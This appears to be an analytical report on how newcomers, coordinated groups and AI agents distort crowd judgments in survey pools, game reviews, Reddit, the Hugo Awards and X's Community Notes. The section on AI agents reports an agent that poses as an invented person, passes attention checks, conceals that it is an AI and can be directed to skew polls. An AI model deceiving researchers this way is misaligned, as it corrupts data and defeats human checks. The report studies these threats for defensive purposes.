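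Kay's data come from a few days in 2024, so they cannot show whether careless people had arrived or careful ones had left. Researchers had been moving to other platforms in the years before, and departures can change a pool as much as arrivals do. Researchers could still find some good workers by vetting accounts individually. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues found that questionnaires became more reliable and valid after CloudResearch began screening the whole Mechanical Turk pool.

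Kay also asked participants whether they were large language models. In the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample, 37% answered yes and 27% answered "English". The "English" answers, at least, suggest that people misunderstood the question, and an AI trying to pass as human would have said no.

### AI agents as newcomers

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys in the role of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans and language models to answer differently, it gave the human answer every time. It also fitted its answers to the role, naming 30% of US state capitals correctly when playing someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree.

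Attention checks catch distracted people and crude programs because both tend to give incoherent answers. An AI agent answers coherently, so it passes these checks, and it also passes gold questions when it knows the answers. Westwood also showed that an agent could follow instructions to shift a poll. Adding 21 such agents to a poll of 1,000 people split 51% to 49% would be enough to change who leads. If one person ran all of them, they would be Sybil accounts.

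Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than surviving in a managed pool, where an agent needs an account with a believable history and platforms look for accounts that behave alike. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. The distinction is still sound, because Westwood tested what an agent can do and did not measure how many agents are in live pools. But an account's history offers less protection if accounts can be bought, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale.

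Rothschild and colleagues also distinguish agents from people who ask a chatbot for help, and studies of live pools differ in which they count. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave respondents on seven platforms tests designed to tell AI agents from humans. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI-assisted answers in a series of surveys with 250 responses. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with the length of their answers to find text they could not have typed.

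| Source | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as coming from agents | 11–16% | 1% or less on every other platform |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants who failed AI-detection tests | About 40% | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |
| Xu and Malkin | AI-assisted answers | Over 80% | Under 10% on Prolific |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Participants whose answers fit AI help or other outsourcing | Not measured | About 9% on Prolific |

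All three studies that included Mechanical Turk found the highest rates there, but their figures for it differ widely. Zhang and colleagues also found that 2.4% of humans failed their tests in person. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly failed the same share of humans online, the true shares of agents would be about 4% on Prolific, 8% on CloudResearch and 39% on Mechanical Turk. Those estimates would still be too high if people who only consulted a chatbot or were distracted also failed.

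Gordon and colleagues' figures could be too low. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that their detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI tools and flagged none of 124 completed by people. That is good evidence that it catches those five tools, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch an agent built to avoid it. Westwood objected that Prolific had funded the study and had not let outsiders examine the detector. Even the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models, because they were of poor quality and the chatbots Gordon's team tested beat humans on nearly every measure.

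Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in the quality of human participants between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI help did. Platforms that recruit their own participants did best, and marketplaces that resell access to other companies' participants did worst. A sudden change of supplier could therefore damage a set of labels more than the AI agents now on most platforms do.

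AI help is harder to spot than carelessness. The Prolific participants whose keystrokes did not match their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so ranking people by performance would have favoured them, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use of language models approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work, and consulting a model can systematically distort people's answers.

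Such distortions make raters less independent of one another. Suppose that a share *s* of a very large pool submits answers from one model family, and that the errors in those answers have the correlation of 0.53 that SynthAVE measured. If everyone else errs independently and all errors have the same variance, the pool is equivalent to at most 1/(0.53 × *s*²) independent raters. That limit is about 230 if 9% of raters submit such answers and about 17 if a third do, however many people the operator pays.

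## Many votes on one target: reviews, community ratings and award ballots

In a paid labeling pool, the operator decides who judges which item, so newcomers' mistakes are spread across many labels. On an open ratings site, people choose what to rate, so an entire influx can land on one item. Suppose a site collects a million ratings a month, and 5,000 newcomers all rate a product that had 500 ratings. The newcomers then supply 91% of that product's ratings. If 90% of the earlier ratings were positive and all the new ones are negative, the product's share of positive ratings falls to about 8%. The site's monthly total rises by only 0.5%, so an operator who watches only site-wide totals would hardly notice.

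### A review bomb, day by day

A review bomb is a burst of hostile reviews aimed at one product. In *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) reconstructed the review bombing of the video game The Last of Us Part II on Metacritic, which publishes critics' scores alongside the average of users' scores from 0 to 10. Trailers had revealed two female leads and a same-sex romance, which gave opponents time to organise, probably on anonymous forums such as 4chan, before the game came out on 19 June 2020.

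About 10,000 English-language reviews arrived in the first two days and another 10,000 in the next two. The next 20,000 took ten days, and the last 10,000 took until 28 July. Very negative reviews dominated the first four to six days and kept the average below 5, while a typical game on the site scores about 7. A wave of very positive reviews followed. Some of these reviewers admitted that the game did not deserve a 10 and said they were offsetting the attack. After 40 days and about 65,000 reviews in all languages, the average settled at 5.7. About 70% of the English-language scores were 0, 1 or 10, which means that few reviewers were as lukewarm as the average.

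Newcomers wrote most of the reviews in both waves. Of the English-language reviewers, 79% had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic. Counting only experienced reviewers would not have raised the score, since they gave the game an average of 4.63, compared with 5.15 from first-time reviewers. Cantone and colleagues found clear signs of fakery in only 1,722 reviews, about 3% of the English ones, though Metacritic may have deleted other fakes before the researchers looked. If most of the accounts belonged to separate people, checks against Sybil accounts would have removed few reviews from either wave.

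Filtering reviews by their wording is also unreliable. Some attackers state their aim, like the reviewer quoted in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) who was "just here to help that score get lower". But almost two thirds of the *Last of Us* reviews that discussed technical matters such as graphics or story also gave a 0, 1 or 10. Some of these reviewers may have been hiding a political motive, and others may simply have loved or hated the game.

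A score can recover if the grievance ends. In May 2024 Sony announced that Helldivers 2 players on Steam, a leading shop for PC games, would have to link a PlayStation account. Video Games Chronicle's *Helldivers 2 dev apologises as it’s hit with over 100,000 negative reviews* reports that the game received more than 100,000 negative reviews in under 48 hours, a third of all the reviews it had ever received. Push Square's *Helldivers 2 User Reviews* (2024) put the eventual number at around 300,000. Sony backed down within days, and moderators of the game's Reddit community asked players to reverse their reviews. According to VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 is no longer the most negatively reviewed game*, the score fell from about 85% positive to a low of around 19%, then climbed back above 70%.

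The Helldivers 2 reviewers coordinated, but they were also customers reporting a real change to something they had bought, and the head of the game's studio called their reaction warranted. Deleting their reviews as brigading would have hidden accurate information from buyers. Players still use the tactic. *Dead by Daylight and TheBurntPeanut DLC Controversy Exposes the Growing Power* (Milburn, 2026) describes a dispute on Steam in November 2026 over extra content tied to a popular streamer.

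### What the platforms changed

Some sites count only verified purchases. In September 2016 Valve, the company that runs Steam, stopped counting reviews from people who had activated a game with a key, a code that developers can sell elsewhere or give away. Valve (2016) said that some developers were using free keys to generate praise, and that at least 160 games had a much higher share of positive reviews from key users than from Steam customers. The rule also excludes honest people who bought the game in another shop or helped fund its development. About 200 games with only one or two reviews lost their score. A purchase check also cannot stop a review bomb by people who own the game, as the Helldivers 2 players did.

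In March 2019 Valve began removing what it calls off-topic review bombs from Steam scores, according to a statement reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. Valve looks for abnormal changes in the number and tone of reviews, and its staff investigate the cause. If they judge it unrelated to the game, they leave every review from that period out of the score, including honest ones. In PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, Valve argues that nobody can read every review and that the bursts are short enough for the loss to matter little.

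Deciding what counts as off-topic is harder than detecting the burst. In 2019 Valve put complaints about copy protection and licence terms in that category, although some buyers care about both. Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's current guide for developers, counts opinions about a company's business practices as valid feedback. According to the guide, surges die down after a few days, and Valve has seen no link between review bombs and sales. Steam shows one score for the past 30 days and another for the game's lifetime, so a short burst drops out of the first score after a month but stays in the second unless Valve removes it. A burst matters more if it pushes a game below 40% positive, because Steam is then less likely to feature the game.

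Since August 2025 Steam has also calculated separate scores by language. PC Gamer reports that this applies to games with more than 2,000 reviews, for each language with at least 200 of them. Separate scores make sense when a translation is bad, and they confine a burst of reviews from one language community to that community's score. But heise online's *Steam differentiates between user reviews by language* notes that someone who uses Steam in German by default sees a score based only on German reviews. That score leaves out French and Chinese reviews, even those that report a fault affecting everyone. Smaller pools are also easier to swing. If 80% of reviews are positive, 1,200 new negative ones would pull a pool of 2,000 down to 50%, but 120 would do the same to a pool of 200.

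In July 2020, Metacritic began making users wait 36 hours after a game's release before reviewing it, to give them time to play. The delay blocks people who attack a game they have not tried, though determined attackers can wait. It also blocks buyers who discover within an hour that a game does not work. Cantone and colleagues propose instead letting people rate a game before release and again afterwards. The site could then separate expectations from experience, and a rush of new accounts before release would look suspicious.

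Asking more customers for their opinions can also dilute a hostile minority, and the influx it produces is honest. In October 2019 Steam began prompting players to review games they had recently played, and reviews rose from about 17,000 to 70,000 a day. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. They inferred that the prompt appears after about three hours of play, so they compared reviews written just above and just below that threshold, before and after the launch. Reviews just above it became 4.25 times as numerous as those just below, and they also became more positive.

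The extra reviews made the score slower to reflect downturns. Chen and colleagues identified downturns from reviews that players wrote in their first two hours, then checked how often a rating label with fixed percentage cut-offs responded. A label based on reviews just above three hours responded to 42% of downturns before the prompt and 12% after it. A label based on reviews just below three hours responded to 41% before and 47% after.

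Part of the reason is that the same fall in the ratio of praise to complaints lowers a high score by less. If that ratio halves, a game with 70% positive reviews drops to 54%, while one with 90% drops only to 82% and may never cross the cut-off for a worse label. The reviews themselves lost little information. Chen and colleagues found no clear drop in how well the full stream of reviews tracked changes in the early ones, because the larger number of reviews made up for their weaker response. Faults that developers acknowledged still lowered the overall score, by 2.9 points after the launch compared with 1.0 before. The prompt does miss people who gave up on a game within three hours, and they may have the most to complain about. Recalibrating the labels would make them respond to more downturns, but also to more random dips.

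### Why a short burst can outlast the voters

Deleting a brigade's votes may not undo its effect, because other people may have voted differently after seeing the score it produced. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured this influence on a social news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly assigned new comments to receive one up vote, one down vote or neither, so any later difference in votes came from the added vote and not from the quality of the comments.

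One artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 100 out of 1,000 readers would otherwise have upvoted it, about 132 now would. The effect accumulated, and comments given an artificial upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

Coordinated praise may therefore do more lasting damage than a coordinated attack, and it is less likely to provoke complaints. But the experiment tested one vote at a time, and readers may be less able to counteract hundreds at once. On Reddit, enough downvotes hide a comment, so fewer people see it and can vote it back up. In the Last of Us case, many people tried to correct the score, but it stayed well below the site's usual level.

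### Communities that absorbed rapid growth

Reddit automatically subscribed new users to the communities on its default list, which doubled NoSleep's membership in a month. Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) used this as a natural experiment in *Better When It Was Smaller*, analysing over 45 million comments from NoSleep and nine other communities added to the list in 2013 and 2014. They compared the year before the change, the six months around it and the year after.

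The average comment's score (up votes minus down votes) fell by about 0.35 points during the transition, but in the following year it was about 0.3 points higher than before the change. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the communities' topics did not become more like those of Reddit as a whole.

These results are reassuring about honest newcomers, but the scores come from the same pool of voters that the influx changed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied newcomers may have outvoted unhappy established members. Scores also rose at Facepalm, a similar community that was not on the default list, so the later increase may reflect a wider trend on the site. But Facepalm had no comparable dip, which suggests that the influx caused the temporary fall.

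Active participation often grew much less than membership. After an initial jump, the number of monthly commenters in NoSleep rose by only 8% over the next year, while in DataIsBeautiful, a community about charts, it tripled. In all ten communities, commenters clustered on a smaller share of posts as the number of active users grew. If votes cluster in the same way, most posts in a large community have few voters, and a small group can still easily swing their scores.

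Moderation seems to have helped. In months when moderators deleted more than about 10% of comments, average scores were 0.61 points higher, a difference larger than the dip during the influx. Moderators chose when to delete more, so this correlation does not prove that the deletions raised the scores. Kiene and colleagues report that NoSleep had a dozen moderators when the influx began and recruited more as it continued. The moderators agreed on decisions in a private forum, limited each user to one story a day and put a reminder of the rules inside the empty comment box.

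All these measures control what people post, and none removes votes. Newcomers commonly misused the voting buttons, and NoSleep's practice of hiding bad material by downvoting it works only while people who know the customs cast most of the votes.

### The 2015 Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards for science fiction show how a well-organised minority can defeat a majority without any fake accounts. Paying members of the annual Worldcon convention nominate works, and the five works named on the most ballots in each category become finalists. Members then choose a winner by ranked voting. In 2015 two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published slates, lists of works for their followers to nominate. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that slate works took all five places in seven of 17 categories,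 and that every eligible slate work became a finalist in six others.

The slates succeeded because everyone else's nominations were scattered. In an example from Quinn and Schneier, 800 voters nominate three works each from a field of 20, and each work gets between 80 and 160 nominations. Another 200 voters all nominate the same five works. Those five get 200 nominations each and fill every place on the ballot, although only a fifth of the voters chose them.

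In the ranked vote, the majority could still reject the slates' finalists by ranking "No Award" above them. "No Award" won in five categories, as many times as in the previous half century. The only winner from a slate was the film Guardians of the Galaxy, which would almost certainly have been a finalist anyway. But the vote could not restore the works that the slates had pushed off the ballot.

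Quinn, Schneier and other fans designed a new way of counting nominations, called E Pluribus Hugo. Each ballot has one point, which is divided equally among the works it names that have not been eliminated. Each round compares the two works with the fewest points and eliminates the one named on fewer ballots. Its points then pass to the remaining works on those ballots. This repeats until only the finalists remain.

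Suppose 40 people nominate works for three places. A bloc of 12 supports X, Y and Z. Nine of its members name all three, two name X and Y, and one names only X. Among the other voters, four name A and B, four name only A, three name only B and six name only C. The last 11 each name a work that nobody else chose, and those 11 works are eliminated first.

| Work | Ballots naming it | Points at first | Points after Z goes out | Points after B goes out |
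|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Y | 11 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Z | 9 | 3 | – | – |
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 | – |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the old rule, X, Y and Z would take all three places with the support of 30% of voters. Under the new rule, Z and Y have the fewest points, and Z is eliminated because it appears on fewer ballots. Y then beats B, and then C, which leaves X, Y and A as the finalists, so the bloc still gets two of the three places.

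If points alone decided each elimination, Y would go out instead of C and the bloc would get only one place. But voters would then have a strong reason to name only their favourite, since every extra choice would take points away from it. Comparing the number of ballots weakens that incentive but leaves blocs somewhat stronger.

Quinn and Schneier tested the rules by adding imaginary blocs to the real 2014 nominations. They also tested a variant that gives each work less than an equal share of a ballot's point when several works on that ballot are still in the running. For example, two remaining works get a third of a point each, and three get a fifth each. The table shows what share of all voters a bloc voting identically needed to win most or all of the five places.

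| Places won by the bloc | Old rule | E Pluribus Hugo | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

The new rule would have changed less in 2015 than these thresholds suggest. On the actual ballots, it would have removed one slate work in six categories and two in two others, so every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. In the category for novelettes (long short stories), about 29% of voters favoured the slates and would still have won four of the five places. Only 24% of the remaining voters had named any of the five most popular works outside the slates, and no counting rule can do much with ballots that name only works with no chance of becoming finalists. 4brad's *Fears confirmed on failure of fix to Hugo awards* called the remedy a failure based on this test.

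The rule also treats voters who sincerely share several favourites like an organised bloc, so a work can lose its place to one that fewer people nominated, as Z lost to A in the example. The count is also harder to explain and check, because the points change after every elimination.

Adopting the rule took longer than organising a slate. The members approved it by 186 votes to 62 in 2015, but their constitution required a second vote a year later. The Rabid Puppies captured most of the places again in 2016. The awards first used the new count in 2017, according to Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo*.

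## Agreement across viewpoints: Community Notes with new and coordinated raters

The 2015 slates captured the Hugo ballot because every nomination counted the same. Community Notes, X's system of volunteer corrections, instead discounts support from people who usually agree with each other. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an early version called Birdwatch used a simple majority threshold, so a large enough group could have published any note it liked.

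Under the current bridging algorithm, a large influx of raters from one side may not change the result, while a few raters whom the algorithm places on the other side can decide it.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which X converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. The model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor.

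The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept measures how lenient a rater is, and the note intercept measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The two factors are positions on a single scale of viewpoints, which in the United States runs roughly from left to right. If a rater's and a note's factors have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. X does not ask about anyone's politics. The algorithm estimates all these values by finding the ones that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings.

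It also adds a penalty for values far from zero, a technique called regularization. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the penalty as 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. To pass the basic test for publication, a note needs an intercept above 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

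Selvam and colleagues show that, once each rater's factor and intercept are fixed, scoring a note means fitting a line through a set of points. Each point is one rating. Its horizontal position is the rater's factor, and its height is the rating minus μ and the rater's intercept. The slope of the line is the note's factor. The line's height where the rater factor is zero is the note's intercept, the extra approval expected from a rater with no leaning either way.

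When a note's raters come from both sides, their ratings largely determine the line the algorithm fits. When they all come from one side, a steep line that is low at the centre (a large factor and a small intercept) fits about as well as a flat, high one (a small factor and a large intercept), and the result depends on the regularization penalty. The penalty is five times as large for an intercept as for a factor of the same size, so the algorithm attributes much of the one-sided support to the factor.

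Suppose 100 people rate a note, and that this is also the average number of ratings per note, by which X scales the penalties. Every rater has a factor of either 0.5 or −0.5, and μ and the rater intercepts are all 0.17, the values that Selvam and colleagues use. The fit then gives these results:

| Who rates the note | "Helpful" ratings | Note factor | Note intercept | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
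| 100 people on one side, all in favour | 100 | 0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| 90 on one side in favour, 10 on the other against | 90 | 0.85 | 0.19 | No |
| 90 on one side and 10 on the other, all in favour | 100 | 0.24 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 50 on each side, 43 of each in favour | 86 | 0.00 | 0.45 | Yes |

A note passes with 86 supporters from both sides but not with 100 from one side. Adding more supporters from that one side hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would raise the note's intercept only to 0.29. This result depends on the intercept and the factor having unequal penalties. If both penalties were 0.15, the note with one-sided support would score 0.47 and pass.

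The discount also depends on where the algorithm places the raters. If the hundred one-sided supporters had factors of 0.2 instead of 0.5, their note would score 0.49. Raters on the smaller side have a lot of influence. With 96 supporters on one side, four on the other are enough to lift the note over the threshold.

### What a new rater must do

X lets people rate notes only if their account is at least six months old and has a verified phone number. Their ratings don't count until they have made at least ten, because the algorithm needs some history to estimate how a person rates (Community Notes, *Contributor helpfulness scores*, 2024 version). *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that about 1.15 million people had joined by March 2025, and that 28.9% of them had rated fewer than ten notes.

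The algorithm then scores notes in two rounds. After the first, it gives each rater a helpfulness score:

rater helpfulness = (*s* − 10*h*) / *t*.

Here *t* is the number of the person's valid ratings, *s* is the number that matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of notes they called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. Only people who score at least 0.66 count in the second round. Someone with 12 valid ratings needs eight matches, and calling one such abusive note helpful disqualifies anyone with fewer than about 30 valid ratings, even if all their ratings matched. The June 2025 code that Truong and colleagues used still required about two thirds of ratings to match.

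A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received a status. This stops newcomers from building a record by copying results they can already see. The note must also end up with a status of helpful or not helpful, and most notes never do.

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes how they gain "rating impact" when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose it when they don't. Once they have enough, they can write notes. The paper also describes a separate "writing impact", which rises when raters find a person's own notes helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted about 405,000 people with permission to write, roughly a third of everyone who had joined.

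These rules work best against careless newcomers, because someone who rates at random will rarely match two thirds of outcomes. But an honest newcomer with an unusual standard of helpfulness may also fail, and their scores would not show the difference. A patient, coordinated group can pass by rating ordinary notes sensibly.

### New countries and the single scale of viewpoints

Opening the programme to another country brings in many new raters at once. X protects the established system by running several versions of the model on different sets of ratings. The guide text in Community Notes' *Fix spelling mistakes in ranking-notes.md*, a proposed correction to X's public documentation, describes two of these versions. The Core model decides the status of notes rated mostly in places where the programme is well established, and it uses only ratings by people who live there. A separate Expansion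 model handles notes rated mainly in places that joined recently.

This separation keeps a new country's raters from shifting the scale on which the algorithm places Americans, but it does not ensure that the scale fits the new country. The model has one factor per person, so it can represent only one main line of disagreement. If a country divides along both class and religion, a note could win support from both classes even though a religious minority would reject it.

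Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested the fit in 13 countries, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They estimated X accounts' political positions from the members of parliament they followed. Then they checked whether an account's position on its country's main political dimension predicted the sign of the factor for notes on its posts. The predictions scored 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the factor reflected attitudes to elites as well as left-right position.

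A single factor therefore captures the main political divide reasonably well in these countries, though it may miss a smaller one. Because the 13 countries all have plenty of notes and the analysis pools data up to March 2025, it cannot show how well the scale fits in a country's first weeks, when nearly every rater has a short history.

Even with a well-fitted scale, notes on the most divisive topics rarely become visible. In the United States, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation became visible, but only 6% of those about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of those about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to the system's design, because a true note that one side dislikes cannot win agreement from both. A partisan influx before an election would mostly add ratings to notes that were unlikely to appear anyway.

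### When bad raters shape the consensus

Truong and colleagues used simulated notes and raters because which notes deserve to be published and which raters are honest cannot be determined from real data. They created 20,000 notes, each with a true helpfulness, and 10,750 raters, each with a true leaning and leniency, then generated about 1.8 million ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern in X's data. They ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and counted how many helpful notes it failed to publish, which they call the suppression rate.

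In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it generally suppressed more than 40% as the simulation varied the raters and notes, even though every rater was honest. The rate exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. The algorithm is supposed to correct for leniency, but it probably cannot do so accurately with few ratings from each person.

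Leniency could easily vary more after an influx of honest raters. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) points out that people in different countries may understand the "helpful" button differently, especially after translation. Newcomers who use the button more sparingly than established raters could keep good notes from appearing, even if both groups agree on the facts.

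Truong and colleagues then added uncoordinated raters who rated poor notes normally but marked down good ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. When these raters marked down good notes only about 70% of the time, the same happened once they exceeded 20% of raters.

The share is small partly because publication requires far more than a majority, which keeps bad notes out but makes good ones easy to block. In the example above, a note that both sides like equally needs more than 80% "helpful" ratings to pass 0.40. If 90% of honest raters approve of it, misraters spread evenly across both sides can block it once they make up about 11% of the pool. In an ordinary majority vote, they would need to make up about 44%.

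The rater-helpfulness filter removed most misraters while they were fairly few. But it assesses raters by whether their ratings match the final result, and once misraters reached about 12% of the pool, they had changed enough results to look reliable. The documentation suggests the filter also misses them because notes they hold just below the threshold usually end with no status, so their ratings of those notes never count against them.

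Any filter that measures newcomers against the consensus has this problem if the newcomers can change the consensus before the filter removes them. Gold questions avoid it because their answers do not depend on the current raters, but Community Notes has no agreed set of correct answers.

A group that targets only notes with one political leaning needs more people but does subtler damage. At about 20% of raters, it suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side and left the other side almost untouched. The share of targeted notes published fell from around 20% to around 1%. An operator might notice this drop, but it would have to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during the attack. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side, the group could do nearly as much damage with as little as 5% of raters.

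These percentages are thresholds in a simulated population. The simulated misraters knew exactly which notes were good enough to publish, whereas real ones would have to guess. The simulation also drew them at random from the whole pool of raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that in practice a small, unusually polarised minority casts a disproportionate share of ratings. If the misraters came from that minority, fewer of them might be enough. Truong and colleagues also described each simulated rater's leaning with a single number, as the algorithm does, which should have made the algorithm's task easier than it is in reality.

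The thresholds also do not imply that X is near collapse, since 12 per cent of its 1.15 million contributors would be about 138,000 people. In a newly added country with 5,000 raters, 600 people would make up the same share.

### Accounts with invented viewpoints

Truong and colleagues studied how bad raters keep good notes hidden. Selvam and colleagues mainly studied the opposite danger, that a few coordinated accounts could get a poor note published. Four of that study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the team simulated the attack using real ratings.

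For each recent note, they estimated the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift its score above 0.40 under the core model alone. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten. This share depends on how widely the added accounts' viewpoints can spread, so the table gives one figure for the range that the simulated accounts achieved and another for the full range among real users.

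| Notes with an intercept below | Range achieved in simulation | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the cut-off for "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure is therefore an upper estimate for notes in the lower half, and notes that raters clearly rejected were safe. As with majority votes, the closest cases are the easiest to change. An accurate note on a divisive subject can also have a low intercept, so a low intercept does not mean that a note is false.

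The weakness exists because the algorithm infers viewpoints from rating history, which an account's owner controls. One person can therefore make several sybil accounts look like people who disagree. A brigade of sincere partisans has a harder task because their past ratings place them on the same side. The bridging algorithm thus protects better against a partisan crowd than against one person with ten accounts, whereas a simple majority vote is more vulnerable to the crowd.

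X adds several checks to the core model. It looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and can drop those ratings or recompute the score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires more ratings for a note if its recalculated score falls short. Finally, a note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. This rule would stop the one-sided crowd with factors of 0.2 in the earlier example, but it adds little protection against Sybil accounts because it uses the same inferred viewpoints as the core model.

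Publishing a note also brings in more raters. Other contributors may mark down a poor note until it disappears, so an attacker might have to keep adding ratings, which the static simulation leaves out. Good notes can be removed the same way. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many published notes back below the threshold in the core model. X makes this slightly harder by letting some published notes stay up until their scores fall below 0.39, and by locking a note's status after two weeks.

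BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that in May 2025 X extended its checks to cover coordination between note writers and raters. When the algorithm finds abnormal correlations, it stops the ratings involved from helping a note to appear. Social Media Today describes this as treating them all as one person's ratings. Friends who honestly share a view can also produce correlated ratings, so a strict version of this check would discount ratings from some sincere newcomers.

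### Asking a sample of raters

In response to their findings, Selvam and colleagues added a defence called population sample filtering to X's live system. It depends on why a contributor rated a note. Some contributors come across a note while reading X, or go looking for it. Others rate it because X asked them to, through a notification or a list headed "Needs Your Help". Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes that list as ten posts chosen to attract ratings from people with diverse perspectives.

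X calculates the note's score in the usual way, then again using only ratings from people it invited to rate the note. If the second score is lower by more than a set margin, X does not show the note. This prevents volunteers who chose the note themselves from publishing it against the judgment of the invited raters. Everyone can still rate any note, so the check does not shrink the pool of raters or slow the collection of ratings.

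Sampling makes an attack expensive because a group can choose its target but not whom X asks. If X invited 1,000 people at random from a pool of 100,000 that included 50 coordinated accounts, it would invite an average of 0.5 coordinated accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note under the core model costs about $30, almost all of it for maintaining ten accounts with phone numbers. If X sampled 1% of raters, the group would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000.

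That estimate assumes random sampling, but invited people choose whether to respond. A well-funded campaign could also afford $3,000 and reuse its accounts, although reuse makes them easier to detect.

Sampling gives much less protection when the whole pool has changed. If misraters make up 12% of all contributors, they will make up about 12% of a random sample too, and the two scores will agree. The same is true of honest newcomers with a different standard. The filter also can only withhold notes, so it cannot publish one that hostile raters have kept below the threshold. It therefore addresses the attack in *Gaming Consensus* far better than the collapse that Truong and colleagues simulated.

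Other defences have drawbacks for honest users. A higher threshold would force attackers to coordinate more ratings, but it would also delay good notes and make them easier to block. Tighter identity checks would exclude some legitimate contributors. Adding factors might represent more kinds of disagreement, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or a certain writing style.

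### AI writers and the human raters they depend on

The AI accounts that have written notes since September 2025 do not rate them, so they add to the raters' work without adding raters. The R Street Institute counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in its study of the programme's first seven months. The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* reports that by May 2026 AI accounts were writing more than half of the notes that raters found helpful, with a peak of 59% on 5 May. That figure excludes notes that an AI drafts and people then revise, and it counts anyone who privately uses a chatbot as human.

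A few accounts can supply so many notes because an AI writer can keep writing without rest. Community Notes has announced that one AI writer wrote over 1,000 helpful notes. It also lets the best AI writers annotate images and videos, and those notes appear automatically on every post with the same media, sometimes thousands of them. A mistake by a small group of raters could therefore spread much further than before.

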